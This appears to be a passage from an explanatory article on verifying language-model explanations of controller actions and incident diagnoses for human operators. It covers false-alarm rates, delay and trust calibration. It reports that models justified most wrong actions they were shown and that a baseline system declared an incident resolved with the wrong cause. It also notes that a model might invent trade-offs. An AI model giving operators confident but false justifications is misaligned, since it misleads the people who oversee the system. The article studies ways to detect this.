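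Raval and colleagues suggest asking models from two companies for an explanation and treating disagreement as a warning. They haven't tested this, but their results on a grid controller's wrong actions give a rough idea of how well it would work. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of 20 wrong actions. If both saw the same 20, they disagreed on at most eight, so at least 12 wrong actions would have passed without a warning.

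### What to show the operator

The check results can appear next to the explanation. The shop's engineer might read: "The database reached 96 percent load at 12:02 and is slowing orders and checkout. Customer numbers are normal for this hour, so they do not explain the load. A stock report started at 12:00. Pausing the report would show whether it is the cause."

Links to the evidence would let the engineer confirm the load and the times within seconds. A graph of the load can't prove what caused it, so the text has to distinguish the measured facts from the suspected cause.

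The sentence about normal customer numbers is contrary evidence. It takes the engineer a moment to read and prevents a wrong guess that many people would make. JustDiag saves such evidence together with its preferred hypothesis, the remaining alternatives, the missing evidence and the next checks. It also labels each case as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled. Engineers at Westermo found a model's stated confidence hard to interpret, and a label that shows what is still missing may be easier to use.

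In one of Bi and colleagues' incidents, a data centre had a surge of connections, a heavy load and slow storage. The version of the system without the procedure marked the case as resolved and attributed it to overloaded disks, which would have sent an engineer to work on them. JustDiag marked the case as stalled. Its leading explanation was an application overwhelmed by the connections, but it kept two alternatives and listed the evidence against a storage fault. It also recommended a check to distinguish between the remaining explanations, which the engineer would have run first.

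The best test to suggest is one whose result depends on which of the rival explanations is correct. Pausing the stock report, for example, will lower the load sharply if the report is the cause, but hardly at all if the customers are. Checking the load again would be pointless, because it would be high under either explanation.

The studies of these systems scored text but did not observe operators using it. Klymenko notes that operators have yet to rate the explanations. In experiments on other tasks, students accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, which gives some support to showing contrary evidence.

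### Delay, false alarms and undeserved trust

Checking an explanation with simple rules takes almost no time. In Klymenko's system, writing the explanation took much longer, typically 0.23 seconds with the smallest model and about 15 seconds with the largest. The largest model's explanations quoted a measurement in 65 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for the smallest. When the model failed to respond, the template appeared within 10.3 seconds. Klymenko suggests showing the template immediately and replacing it when the explanation is ready.

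Thorough checks are slower. JustDiag took an average of 457 seconds per incident, 141 seconds more than the version without its procedure, and used 42 percent more tokens. An engineer in a long outage can wait that long, but an operator whose plant is minutes from a shutdown may not be able to. One solution is to look up numbers, times and the map before showing the explanation, and to mark the causal links as untested until the slower checks finish.

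Checks also raise false alarms. Suppose ten of 100 explanations are wrong, and a check flags eight of them and nine of the 90 right ones. More than half of its 17 warnings are false, and operators may learn to ignore them. If 50 of the 100 explanations were wrong, the same check would give 40 correct warnings and five false ones. A check is therefore most useful where explanations are often wrong, and developers should measure its false alarms on a realistic mix of right and wrong explanations.

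A weak check can let through more wrong explanations than no check at all if operators trust whatever passes it. Suppose operators would catch five of ten wrong explanations on their own, while a weak check, such as looking up the numbers, might catch only two. If operators stop looking once an explanation is marked "checked", eight wrong explanations get through instead of five. Those eight are also harder to spot, because their numbers are right.

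Galitsky (2026), in *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification*, found that explanations supported by a logic program made people better at detecting false statements and also raised their trust. This is encouraging, but a label with no explanation may raise trust without helping anyone find errors. With a label such as "numbers and times confirmed, cause not tested", the operator would at least know what to check.

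### Proposed fixes without a test

Raval and colleagues propose several changes to the prompt for a language model that explains a controller's actions. The model could assess whether an action was justified, rather than only explain why the controller chose it, as in the original prompt. It could also compare the action with the controller's next-best option and describe the trade-off. In the greenhouse, such an explanation might be: "The controller is cooling now. Its next-best option was to wait one step, which would have used less energy but let the air warm above 25°C."

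The researchers have tested none of these changes and consider this a shortcoming of their study. They would first test the comparison with the next-best option, because it makes the model evaluate the action without hinting at what is wrong. For this comparison, the model would need the controller's ratings of both options, which the models in their experiment did not receive. Without the ratings, a model might invent the trade-off and give the operator two false reasons.

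A model told to look for unjustified actions may also object to justified ones. Raval and colleagues therefore ask that any test of a fix measure how often it flags both wrong and right actions. They also propose a study in which about ten people try to pick out the explanations based on corrupted readings. A study of that size could show whether such explanations fool most people, but it would be too small to detect a modest improvement from a new prompt.
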